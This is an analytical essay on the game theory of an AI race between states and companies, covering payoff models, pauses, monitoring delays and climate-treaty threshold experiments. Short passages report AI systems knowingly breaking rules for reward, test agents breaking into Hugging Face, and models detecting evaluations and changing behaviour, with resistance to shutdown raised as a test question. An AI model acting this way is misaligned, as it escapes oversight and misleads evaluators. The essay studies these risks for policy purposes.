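A lead measured in months is worth more if progress speeds up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, suggests that the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be the first stage of a feedback loop that speeds up progress. It quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the article, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

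At ten times the usual pace, seven months would bring almost six years of ordinary progress. A follower that began the same acceleration seven months later would stay about six years behind until the leader slowed down. Six years is a large gap in military technology, so a seven-month lead that matters little today could matter a great deal during such an acceleration.

The advantage of arriving first may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped its bomb programme. The precedent isn't conclusive, because the American arsenal was small at first and the government chose not to use it for either purpose. But it shows that a country can have a revolutionary weapon years before its rival without gaining control over the rival.

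Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned in 2025 whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent opponent, and others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Sceptics of rapid acceleration add that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, so a leader with six years' worth of better submarine designs would still have to build the submarines.

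That objection is weaker for advantages in software. A system that could break into an enemy's command networks would need no new factories, and the leader could use it as soon as it worked. The argument that a lead of a few months could be decisive therefore depends heavily on how much military power software alone can provide, and on how well rivals can defend their networks with somewhat older AI. Neither side has good evidence on these questions.

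### Racing for a prize that may not exist

States decide whether to race based on how much they believe arriving first is worth. In the illustration of two states that can wait, a state deployed early if coming second would cost it more than 0.2. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that coming second would cost nothing and a 30 percent chance that it would cost 0.9. The expected cost is 0.27, above the 0.2 threshold, so the government deploys early even though it thinks coming second would probably cost nothing.

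A government that doesn't believe arriving first brings a large advantage may still race if its rival does believe it, because it may expect the rival to deploy a dangerous system regardless and think its own would be safer. Precautions can also spread the belief. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that preparations one country regards as sensible hedging may look like aggression to another. Even an unfounded fear that AI could make a first strike possible might make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

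Statements by political leaders encourage the belief that arriving first brings a large advantage. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. In 2024 a commission advising the American Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

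Two episodes described by Emery-Xu and colleagues show how strongly a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to drive the American project, but Germany never came close to building one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, hoping that the United States would give up competing. Instead the US Air Force concluded that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

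## Does the risk of a shared catastrophe make restraint self-interested?

The "suicide region" argument assumes that a rival will race whatever happens, so a state suffers any disaster whether it leads or follows. But if the rival might hold back, a state that starts a race creates a danger that might not otherwise exist, for itself as well as everyone else. If that danger is large enough, restraint could be in the state's own interest.

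### The same stakes can produce four different games

In this illustration, two powers each value survival at 8, sole control of the most powerful AI at a further 2, and shared control at a further 1. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and they share control, so each gets 9. If only one races, a catastrophe destroys both with probability q, and otherwise the racer gets 10 and the other gets 8. If both race, a catastrophe destroys both with probability r, and otherwise they share control and each gets 9.

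The table gives what one power can expect, which is each payoff multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it.

| q | r | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back, rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 8.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 | Chicken |
| 20% | 25% | 9 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.75 | Assurance game |
| 20% | 30% | 9 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.3 | Harmony: holding back is always best |

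If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when q is below 10 percent. If the rival races, racing too is better only when it reduces the chance of survival by less than a ninth. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does in a prisoner's dilemma, and it is never the better choice in a harmony game.

The danger a second racer adds therefore matters as much as the danger the first creates. If the whole danger comes from the first system to reach some level of capability, a second racer might add nothing, and r equals q. Any risk above 10 percent then produces an assurance game. If each racer is dangerous independently of the other, the prisoner's dilemma ends when q reaches 10 percent and harmony begins just above 11 percent, so an assurance game occurs only in the narrow range between them. A q of 20 percent, for example, implies an r of 36 percent, and holding back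 is best whatever the other does.

Whether restraint is self-interested also depends on the value of winning. If sole control were worth a further 8 instead of 2, racing alone would be the better choice at any risk below 44 percent.

### The case for an assurance game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game if the risk is high enough. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation deters attack. Ash thinks building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the risk of doom is well above 50 percent.

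In the post's model, winning the race is worth W, and each side loses D if the winner loses control of the system, which happens with probability p whether one side raced or both did. If nobody builds the system, both sides get zero. A side that races alone expects (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is above W/(W + D). If D equals W, that threshold is 50 percent, as Ash supposed. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 percent, and if D is 99 times W, it is 1 percent.

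How much a side would suffer by losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a side that races alone can't lose. But it does affect how much a side must trust its rival before holding back makes sense. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and that p is 20 percent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will. If losing is as bad as doom, the chance must be at least 80 percent. So Ash has a point about the danger of being the only one to hold back, even though that danger doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

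One reader of the post objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning as much as survival, which would push the threshold back up to 50 percent. The author replied that people in government don't take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The author also conceded that if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, the game becomes deadlock at very low levels of risk. And if the loser's system could also cause doom, the game could become harmony at high levels of risk.

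Another weakness is the assumption that nothing changes if neither side builds. If two powers pause, they keep their positions relative to the rest of the world only if no third party catches up.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also find an assurance game. They start by assuming, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a race has three dangers.

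The first is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons a rival might not attack. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might not know about the project, though they think secrecy is unlikely at the scale required. Or it might expect to win, but this requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

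The second danger is loss of control. To overpower every army and every other AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve so fast that others could not catch up. Control methods would then have to keep working as the system became many times more capable, with little time to develop new ones.

The third danger is tyranny at home, because the few people in control of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as its enemies. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

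Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could agree to hold back even if checks on compliance were far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (This assumes their table lists the second player's payoff first. Read the usual way, it describes a harmony game, in which holding back is better whatever the rival does.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

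That figure depends entirely on the payoffs, and another example in the same paper points the other way. Suppose the United States believes that it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, it will build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build. An inspection regime that satisfied a government in the first example could be far too weak in the second.

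Each of the three dangers is also open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. The paper adds that a government that could see a rival's AI improving explosively might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

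Governments may also give loss of control less weight than the argument for self-interested restraint requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when faced with the possibility that the first atomic bomb test would burn up the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

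The danger of tyranny may be the weakest deterrent of the three. Tyranny threatens citizens, but the people who decide whether to race may expect to be in control. The loss of democracy also doesn't deter a government that already rules without elections.

### What happens when one side is ahead

So far the two sides have been equally strong. Roussel and colleagues, in their paper of May 2026, let one state lead the other. Each state either races or pauses. If a state that raced wins, it loses control of its system with a probability of 15 percent. If a state that paused wins, its system is safe, but pausing reduces its chance of winning. Four variables describe the situation:

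- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, applies to both states and uses the same scale, so a C of 5 means that the disaster is five times as bad as a safe victory is good.
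- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker state wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Suppose two states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but 15 percent of its victories end in disaster. Its expected payoff is then about 0.70 − 0.12C, so it does better by pausing if C is above 1.6. If the other state is already racing, a state that pauses has only an 18 percent chance of winning and still suffers if the racer loses control, so pausing is better only if C is above 8.9.

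Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, states will pause if they trust each other to do so and race if they don't. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the values of C that produce each world when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

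| Capability gap (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | – | – | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Racing is more attractive when the states are level, because cutting corners then changes the odds of winning most. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if the two are level, but only from 88 to 97 percent if it leads by 0.2. A race between level states can therefore persist until C reaches 8.9, whereas a state with a lead of 0.2 will pause whatever its rival does once C is above 1.4.

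But parity also makes a mutual pause possible when a disaster would do less harm. Level states can agree to pause once C is above 1.6, whereas a state that is behind by 0.2 will keep racing until C reaches 3.6. The trailing state seldom wins, so it seldom causes the disaster and has little to lose by taking risks. If the United States and China are nearly level, trust could therefore do a great deal to bring about a pause. If one is far ahead, a pause depends on whether the other fears losing control enough to stop racing.

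A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two figures for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also helps. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the figures are 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the states always wins, so σ measures luck.

The assumed risk of 15 percent has a larger effect than it first appears to, because it also sets how much speed a state gives up by pausing. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers and describe it as the estimated risk of catastrophe in a broad sense, including permanent loss of human control. If it were 30 percent, two level states could agree to pause at a C of 0.6, but they would not escape a race already under way until C reached 21. The higher risk makes them more willing to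 agree, but it also makes a racing rival faster and therefore harder to ignore.

If both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. The model therefore leaves out what people would lose by waiting for medicines and economic growth, which makes a moratorium look less harmful than it might be.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as very harmful, and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite the expert warnings of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November, and the international network of safety institutes that governments agreed to form in May 2024. This is weak evidence of willingness to pause, since a government gives up very little by signing a declaration or opening an institute.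 President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The opinion polls they cite mostly measure how worried people are, and that worry may reflect how likely people think a disaster is rather than how bad they think it would be.

The model also assumes that both states consider a disaster equally bad and choose only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a state's choice really results from contests within it, such as presidential elections every four years.

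### A catastrophe threshold makes cooperation easier if everyone knows where it is

Some economists have also asked whether fear of a catastrophe could replace the enforcement that climate treaties lack. A catastrophe threshold is a level of emissions beyond which the risk of disaster rises sharply, for example because an ice sheet starts to collapse. Barrett (2013) showed in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a known threshold can turn climate policy from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

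The linear model can illustrate why. With ten countries, b = 1 and c = 3.5, a country that left a complete agreement would save 3.5 and lose 1, for a gain of 2.5. Now suppose that unless all ten abate, a disaster occurs in which each country loses an additional X. If X is more than 2.5, no country gains by leaving, because its departure would trigger the disaster. Everyone abating is therefore stable. So is nobody abating, since one country could not prevent the disaster alone. This is an assurance game, and a treaty only has to bring the countries to the better outcome.

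Now suppose that nobody knows how many countries have to abate, and that every number from one to ten is equally likely. A country that leaves a complete agreement raises the risk of disaster by only ten percentage points, so staying is worthwhile only if X is more than 25. If X is 10, the ten countries would be far better off if they all abated, but each is better off leaving. Uncertainty about the threshold makes this a prisoner's dilemma again. With 100 countries, X would have to be more than 250. With two players, uncertainty only doubles the loss needed to keep both in the agreement.

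Barrett reaches the same conclusion in a model with rising costs of abatement. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference, because countries can plan for its average size. Even with a known threshold, the disaster has to be severe for restraint to be in each country's interest. In one example with 20 countries, avoiding the disaster is worthwhile for the group if the disaster would cost each country at least 50, but no country will do its full share unless the disaster would cost it at least 420.5. Between those figures, a treaty fails completely.

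An earlier experiment shows how a threshold can leave a country worse off if it quits a treaty. Six players each had €40 and had to contribute €120 between them. If they contributed less, each would lose their remaining money with a probability of 90 percent. Barrett calculates that under a treaty each player would pay €20 and keep €20. If one left, the other five would do best to cut their contributions to €16.80 each. The leaver could then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a 10 percent chance of keeping €40. Either way it would expect €4 instead of €20. Only half of the groups avoided the loss, probably because the players weren't allowed to talk.

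This punishment would not work for AI if danger comes only from the most advanced system. The remaining members of an agreement could not relax their own restraint and leave the deserter to make up the difference, because the deserter is the one building the dangerous system.

### The experiment on uncertain thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten and didn't know the game was about climate change. Each could buy ten chips for €0.10 apiece and another ten for €1 apiece. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

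In other versions, after everyone had contributed, a computerised spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips) or both. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

When the players know that 150 chips are needed, a player whose group is one chip short will pay €1 to avoid losing €15. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The buyer also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays, and so spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the group gains €2.

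| | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who did, but contributed about half as much. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged, while about four in five of those who didn't know it gave less. Many of the players who didn't know it bought all ten cheap chips and then stopped, although the theory predicted that they would give nothing. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold contributed enough to reduce the risk at all. They reduced it to between 80 and 93 percent, and catastrophe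 struck all four when the wheel was spun.

In both of the groups that knew everything and still lost, a single player gave much less than promised. When every contribution is needed, one broken promise can be enough to make the whole group lose.

Cooperation can work even when some uncertainty remains. By the arithmetic above, players could coordinate on the top of the range if it were no wider than about 16 chips, because each chip would then lower the risk by enough to be worth contributing. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line between small and large uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with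 none, though less than with a known one.

These players were students with a few euros at stake, all in the same position, and they knew the odds. In another experiment, players who did not know how likely each possible threshold was cooperated even less.

### Where does the danger begin for AI?

AI resembles the uncertain case. Nobody knows at what level of capability a system could escape human control, and researchers disagree about whether there is a sharp threshold. That level could also rise, because better control methods would let people safely build more capable systems. The parties to an agreement could set a clear limit, such as a cap on training compute, but they would not know whether crossing it would be dangerous, so it would not deter them as a known threshold for catastrophe does.

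When the threshold is uncertain, rivals are also tempted to go a little further. Suppose danger begins somewhere in the next 20 steps of capability, with an equal chance at each. The first step then carries a 5 percent risk. With the stakes from the start of this section, and if a second racer adds no danger, two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma whenever the risk is below 10 percent, so if they look only one step ahead, both will take the step. If they survive, the second step carries a risk of one in 19, the third one in 18, and so on. The risk doesn't reach 10 percent until the eleventh step. By then the rivals have taken ten steps that each seemed worth taking, with an even chance of disaster in total.

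If everyone knew that the danger began at the eleventh step, both would stop at the tenth, since crossing the line would be suicide.

People may also become more confident with each safe step, even though the next step in the illustration is riskier than the last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the same complacency about nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail. If there may be no danger at all, each safe step is some evidence of that, so the growing confidence isn't wholly irrational.

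AI is an easier case than climate change in one respect. Uncertainty is so damaging among 190 countries partly because each country's emissions barely change the risk, whereas with two or three AI developers, each one's restraint changes it a lot. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about large emitters, whose cooperation is needed to stay below a threshold such as two degrees of warming. China or the United States has a selfish reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will.

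### Acting on different estimates

People who study or build AI disagree widely about how dangerous it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that 40 percent of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters that severe.

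Company leaders also differ on the risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is not zero, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that it is probably not negligible. The post also cites polls of Americans. In February 2026, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. In October 2025, 53 percent told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday.

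These differences matter because the estimates fall on both sides of 10 percent, the turning point in the illustration. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma if it accepts the median forecast of extinction, but in an assurance game if it accepts Amodei's estimate.

Two rivals can also be in different games if they estimate the risk differently. Suppose that power A puts the risk at 20 percent and power B at 5 percent, and that a second racer doesn't add to the risk. B races whatever A does. If A holds back, B expects 9.5 from racing and 9 from holding back, and if A races, B expects 8.55 from racing and 7.6 from holding back. A would prefer that both hold back, but it can see that B will race, and it then expects 7.2 from racing and 6.4 from holding back. So both race. Evidence that raises A's estimate won't change this unless it also raises B's above 10 percent.

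The most optimistic developer decides the outcome, a problem that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* connects with the "unilateralist's curse". If several developers estimate the same risk and each makes honest mistakes, the one with the lowest estimate will go ahead first, and that estimate is usually too low. Adding developers makes the problem worse, even if none of them is reckless.

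Sincere agreement about the risk may not be enough either, because each side also has to know what the other believes. If A and B both put the risk at 20 percent, but A thinks B probably considers the danger exaggerated, A will race as a precaution. Public statements are a poor guide, because a government that wanted its rival to slow down would have reason to sound frightened whether it was or not. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control in a speech, but outsiders can't easily tell how much that reflects Chinese policy.

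### What could bring estimates closer together?

The most persuasive evidence would be something both sides can see and neither can easily fake. Accidents are the clearest example. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to systems that knowingly break rules to get a reward, and cites investigations published in August 2026 into how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People can still draw opposite conclusions from such incidents, because a pessimist will notice that the agents escaped and an optimist will notice that people found out and stopped them.

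Tests before an accident would be better, but they have become harder to interpret. Frontier systems can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A good result may therefore reassure a developer without convincing its rival, which cannot know whether the system would behave the same way outside the test.

Governments might get more out of tests if they agreed beforehand which results would count as a warning. Optimists and pessimists would each have to predict, for example, whether a more capable system would resist being shut down, and both would find it harder to explain away a surprise. This would not locate the exact threshold, but the experiments on uncertainty suggest that a narrower range might be enough.

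Joint research could also help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that countries might cooperate on safety research even if they can't agree on anything else, and that this would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. A government is also more likely to believe an alarming result if its own scientists helped produce it. But a race encourages secrecy, so this cooperation is easiest early, before the rivals most need it.

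Researchers could also study whether a second project adds much danger beyond that of the first, which the surveys mentioned here do not cover. If it does, a state has reason to hold back even when its rival races, so it needs to trust that rival far less.

Better evidence would not necessarily favour restraint. If it led two governments to agree that the risk was only 3 percent, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

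## Can rivals hold back without a treaty?

Two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma may still hold back without a treaty if they expect to face each other again, because each can respond to the other's restraint or racing by doing the same.

### What repetition needs

In the linear model with two players, b = 1 and c = 1.5, each player gains 0.5 a year if both hold back, 1 if it races alone and nothing if both race. Suppose each player holds back until it sees the other race, then races every year after that. Holding back is the better choice if each player values a gain next year at least half as much as the same gain now.

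Rivals also need to expect more rounds. Suppose a player values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's, but there is an even chance that somebody ends the contest by winning it within the year. Next year's gain is then worth only 47.5 percent of this year's, and both players race. A known final round is worse still. Nobody can reward restraint after the last round, so both race in it. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

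Finally, each player has to see what the other is doing. If a player cheats unnoticed for two years, it collects the gain from cheating twice. Restraint then holds only if players value a gain next year at 71 percent or more of the same gain this year, up from 50 percent. If the cheating goes unnoticed for four years, the threshold is 84 percent.

Barrett objects that the parties would rather forgive cheating than carry out the threatened punishment. This objection matters less with two players, because they always have a milder penalty that they would not both agree to waive.

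### Does AI meet these conditions?

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that most global problems of this kind become easier with time, but that AI does not. In overfishing, for example, each fleet does best in a single season by catching all it can. But the fleets meet again every year, so those that hold back can punish those that don't, and overfishing eventually leaves little even for the cheats. The prisoner's dilemma then turns into a stag hunt. According to the essay, climate policy follows the same path because the damage builds up visibly and countries have decades to respond to one another.

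AI capability, by contrast, does not run out as developers use it, and a leader's advantage may grow. If the first developer of AGI secures its position permanently, its rivals get no later chance to compete. Outsiders also cannot easily see a rival's lead or a flaw in its safety methods. The essay therefore treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma that lasts until the players change their beliefs about the prize.

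The climate side of this comparison is doubtful. Overfishing shrinks the catch of the country that cheats, but a coal plant produces as much electricity in a hotter world as in a cooler one. In the linear model, a country that stops abating saves c and loses b, no matter how much damage has already accumulated. The loss b rises only if each additional tonne does more harm than the last. Countries have also interacted over many rounds, with fairly visible emissions, yet Banihashemi and colleagues found that the record up to 2022 fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt.

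The AI race has also had many rounds so far. Developers release new models several times a year, and leads have lasted months. The race would come down to a single decisive round only if it ended with a permanent winner, and nobody knows when that would happen. Rivals can cooperate more easily when they don't know when the race will end, as long as the end is unlikely to come soon. But if company leaders come to believe that AGI is a year away, the prospect of future rounds will no longer give them a strong reason to hold back, just when restraint matters most.

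The essay accepts that the game would move toward a stag hunt if both sides expected a racer to lose control of what it built. It also considers the objection that the superpowers reached partial agreements on nuclear weapons even though these, too, offered a lasting advantage. It replies that nuclear states could retaliate after an attack and detect each other's tests, and had decades to build up diplomacy, while AI may allow only years.

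Speed matters less than that reply suggests, because cooperation depends on how far ahead one side can get by cheating before its rival responds. Fast progress is dangerous mainly if rivals don't also get faster at detecting cheating.

### Advancing only as fast as safety allows

Roussel and colleagues model a single round but suggest that a game of successive moves would be more realistic. They expect pausing to be rational in such a game until further safety gains are worth less than getting ahead of the opponent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by two economists, analyses a game of this kind.

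In one model, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and their capability accumulates. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the leading company is above the threshold, and the risk stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

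The economists compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies always advance at full speed. In the pacing profile, companies that are level at the safety threshold advance together at speed g and never face danger. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. A company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses how far to go before it stops and waits.

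Suppose a racing company adds one unit of capability a month and a pacing company adds half a unit (g = 0.5). Each unit raises a company's own profit by 10 percent (α = 0.10) and lowers its rival's by 6 percent (β = 0.06). Each company's profit then grows by a net 4 percent a month if both race and 2 percent if both pace. If the hazard is constant, pacing together is at least as good as racing together once the hazard reaches the difference, 2 percent a month. The general formula for this threshold is (1 − g)(α − β).

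Suppose a company's rival will race whatever the company does. If the company slows to the speed of safety, it loses 5 percent a month, or (1 − g)α, because it gives up half of its own growth while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If the two are level, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival keeps advancing the frontier. Only a company with a lead can make itself safer by slowing down, and this is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5 percent a month.

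| Hazard above the safety threshold | What both companies prefer | Which profiles are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a month | Racing together | Racing |
| 2% to 5% a month | Pacing together | Racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a month | Pacing together | Pacing |

When the monthly risk of disaster is between 2 and 5 percent, two companies can therefore get stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave. A 5 percent monthly risk adds up to a 45 percent chance of disaster in a year. But in this model, pacing together is possible whenever both companies prefer it. Because each sees the other's moves immediately and can respond, the prisoner's dilemma is replaced by deadlock at low risk, where both prefer to race, and by an assurance game at moderate risk, where each prefers to pace if the other does.

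A threat to race forever after any cheating sustains permanent pacing in exactly the same cases, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. If the companies are patient enough, such threats can also support a more profitable arrangement in which they take turns racing, each accepting some danger in return for faster growth. This arrangement puts everyone else at risk.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it reduces the growth companies give up. If g rises to 0.8 in the illustration, the two cutoffs fall to 0.8 and 2 percent a month. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, a race can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

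Companies that have already raced far past the threshold may not stop. With a hazard of 3 percent and future profits discounted by 10 percent a month, companies level with each other would pause to let safety catch up only if the wait were 2.6 months or less. With a discount rate of 5 percent a month, they would wait up to 6.4 months.

A company can try to start a slowdown and lose little if the attempt fails. In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, finds that the rival is still racing, and starts racing again. Its payoff is only about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced throughout. That figure depends on the chosen parameters and on the lead being small.

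The model leaves out harm to anyone but the companies. In the illustration, both would choose to race at a hazard of 1.9 percent a month, or about a 20 percent chance of disaster in a year. In the model, the companies also know exactly where the safety threshold is. The experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that this makes cooperation much easier than it would be in reality.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

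Companies build and test models before releasing them, so a company that claims to be holding back can race in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this by assuming that rivals see a company's capability only after a fixed delay. By the time they notice, the company that cheated has a head start, and racing in response doesn't erase it.

The table shows the longest delay at which pacing remains stable, calculated from the paper's formula using the numbers above, a constant hazard, and a discount rate of 10 percent a month.

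| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a month | Pacing is never stable |
| 2.5% a month | 2.2 months |
| 3% a month | 4.8 months |
| 4% a month | 12.5 months |
| 5% a month or more | Any delay |

Here too, more patience helps. Lowering the discount rate to 5 percent a month raises the longest delay at which pacing is stable from 4.8 to 11.8 months for a 3 percent hazard. Mutual racing is also stable at any delay, so revealing internal progress makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

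In this version of the model, a hidden system brings in no money and poses no danger until it is released. Real developers can use unreleased models to speed up their research, which makes secrecy more rewarding. Unreleased models can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay, and a formal agreement could build on this idea.

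The same two economists had already studied delay and distrust in a model where a company that stops cannot start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

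In one model of a race between two AI companies, each new step of capability may set off a disaster. Once both companies stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. Suppose another month of progress would at first raise a company's profit by 10 percent, and that this gain falls by half a point each month while the monthly hazard rises from zero by half a point. A company racing alone would stop in month 10, when both reach 5 percent. Each of two racing companies therefore knows that if it stops then, the other will too. If each can see exactly what the other is doing, both stop by month 10 at the latest. If they stop in month 10, they will have run a 22 percent chance of disaster.

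If it takes too long for one company to learn that the other has stopped, stopping gives the rival a long head start, and racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. If companies learn sooner, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Both therefore go somewhat further than they would if each could always see what the other was doing.

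Fudenberg and Koh then consider companies that are unsure whether their rival will ever stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two companies that are both willing to stop almost always do.

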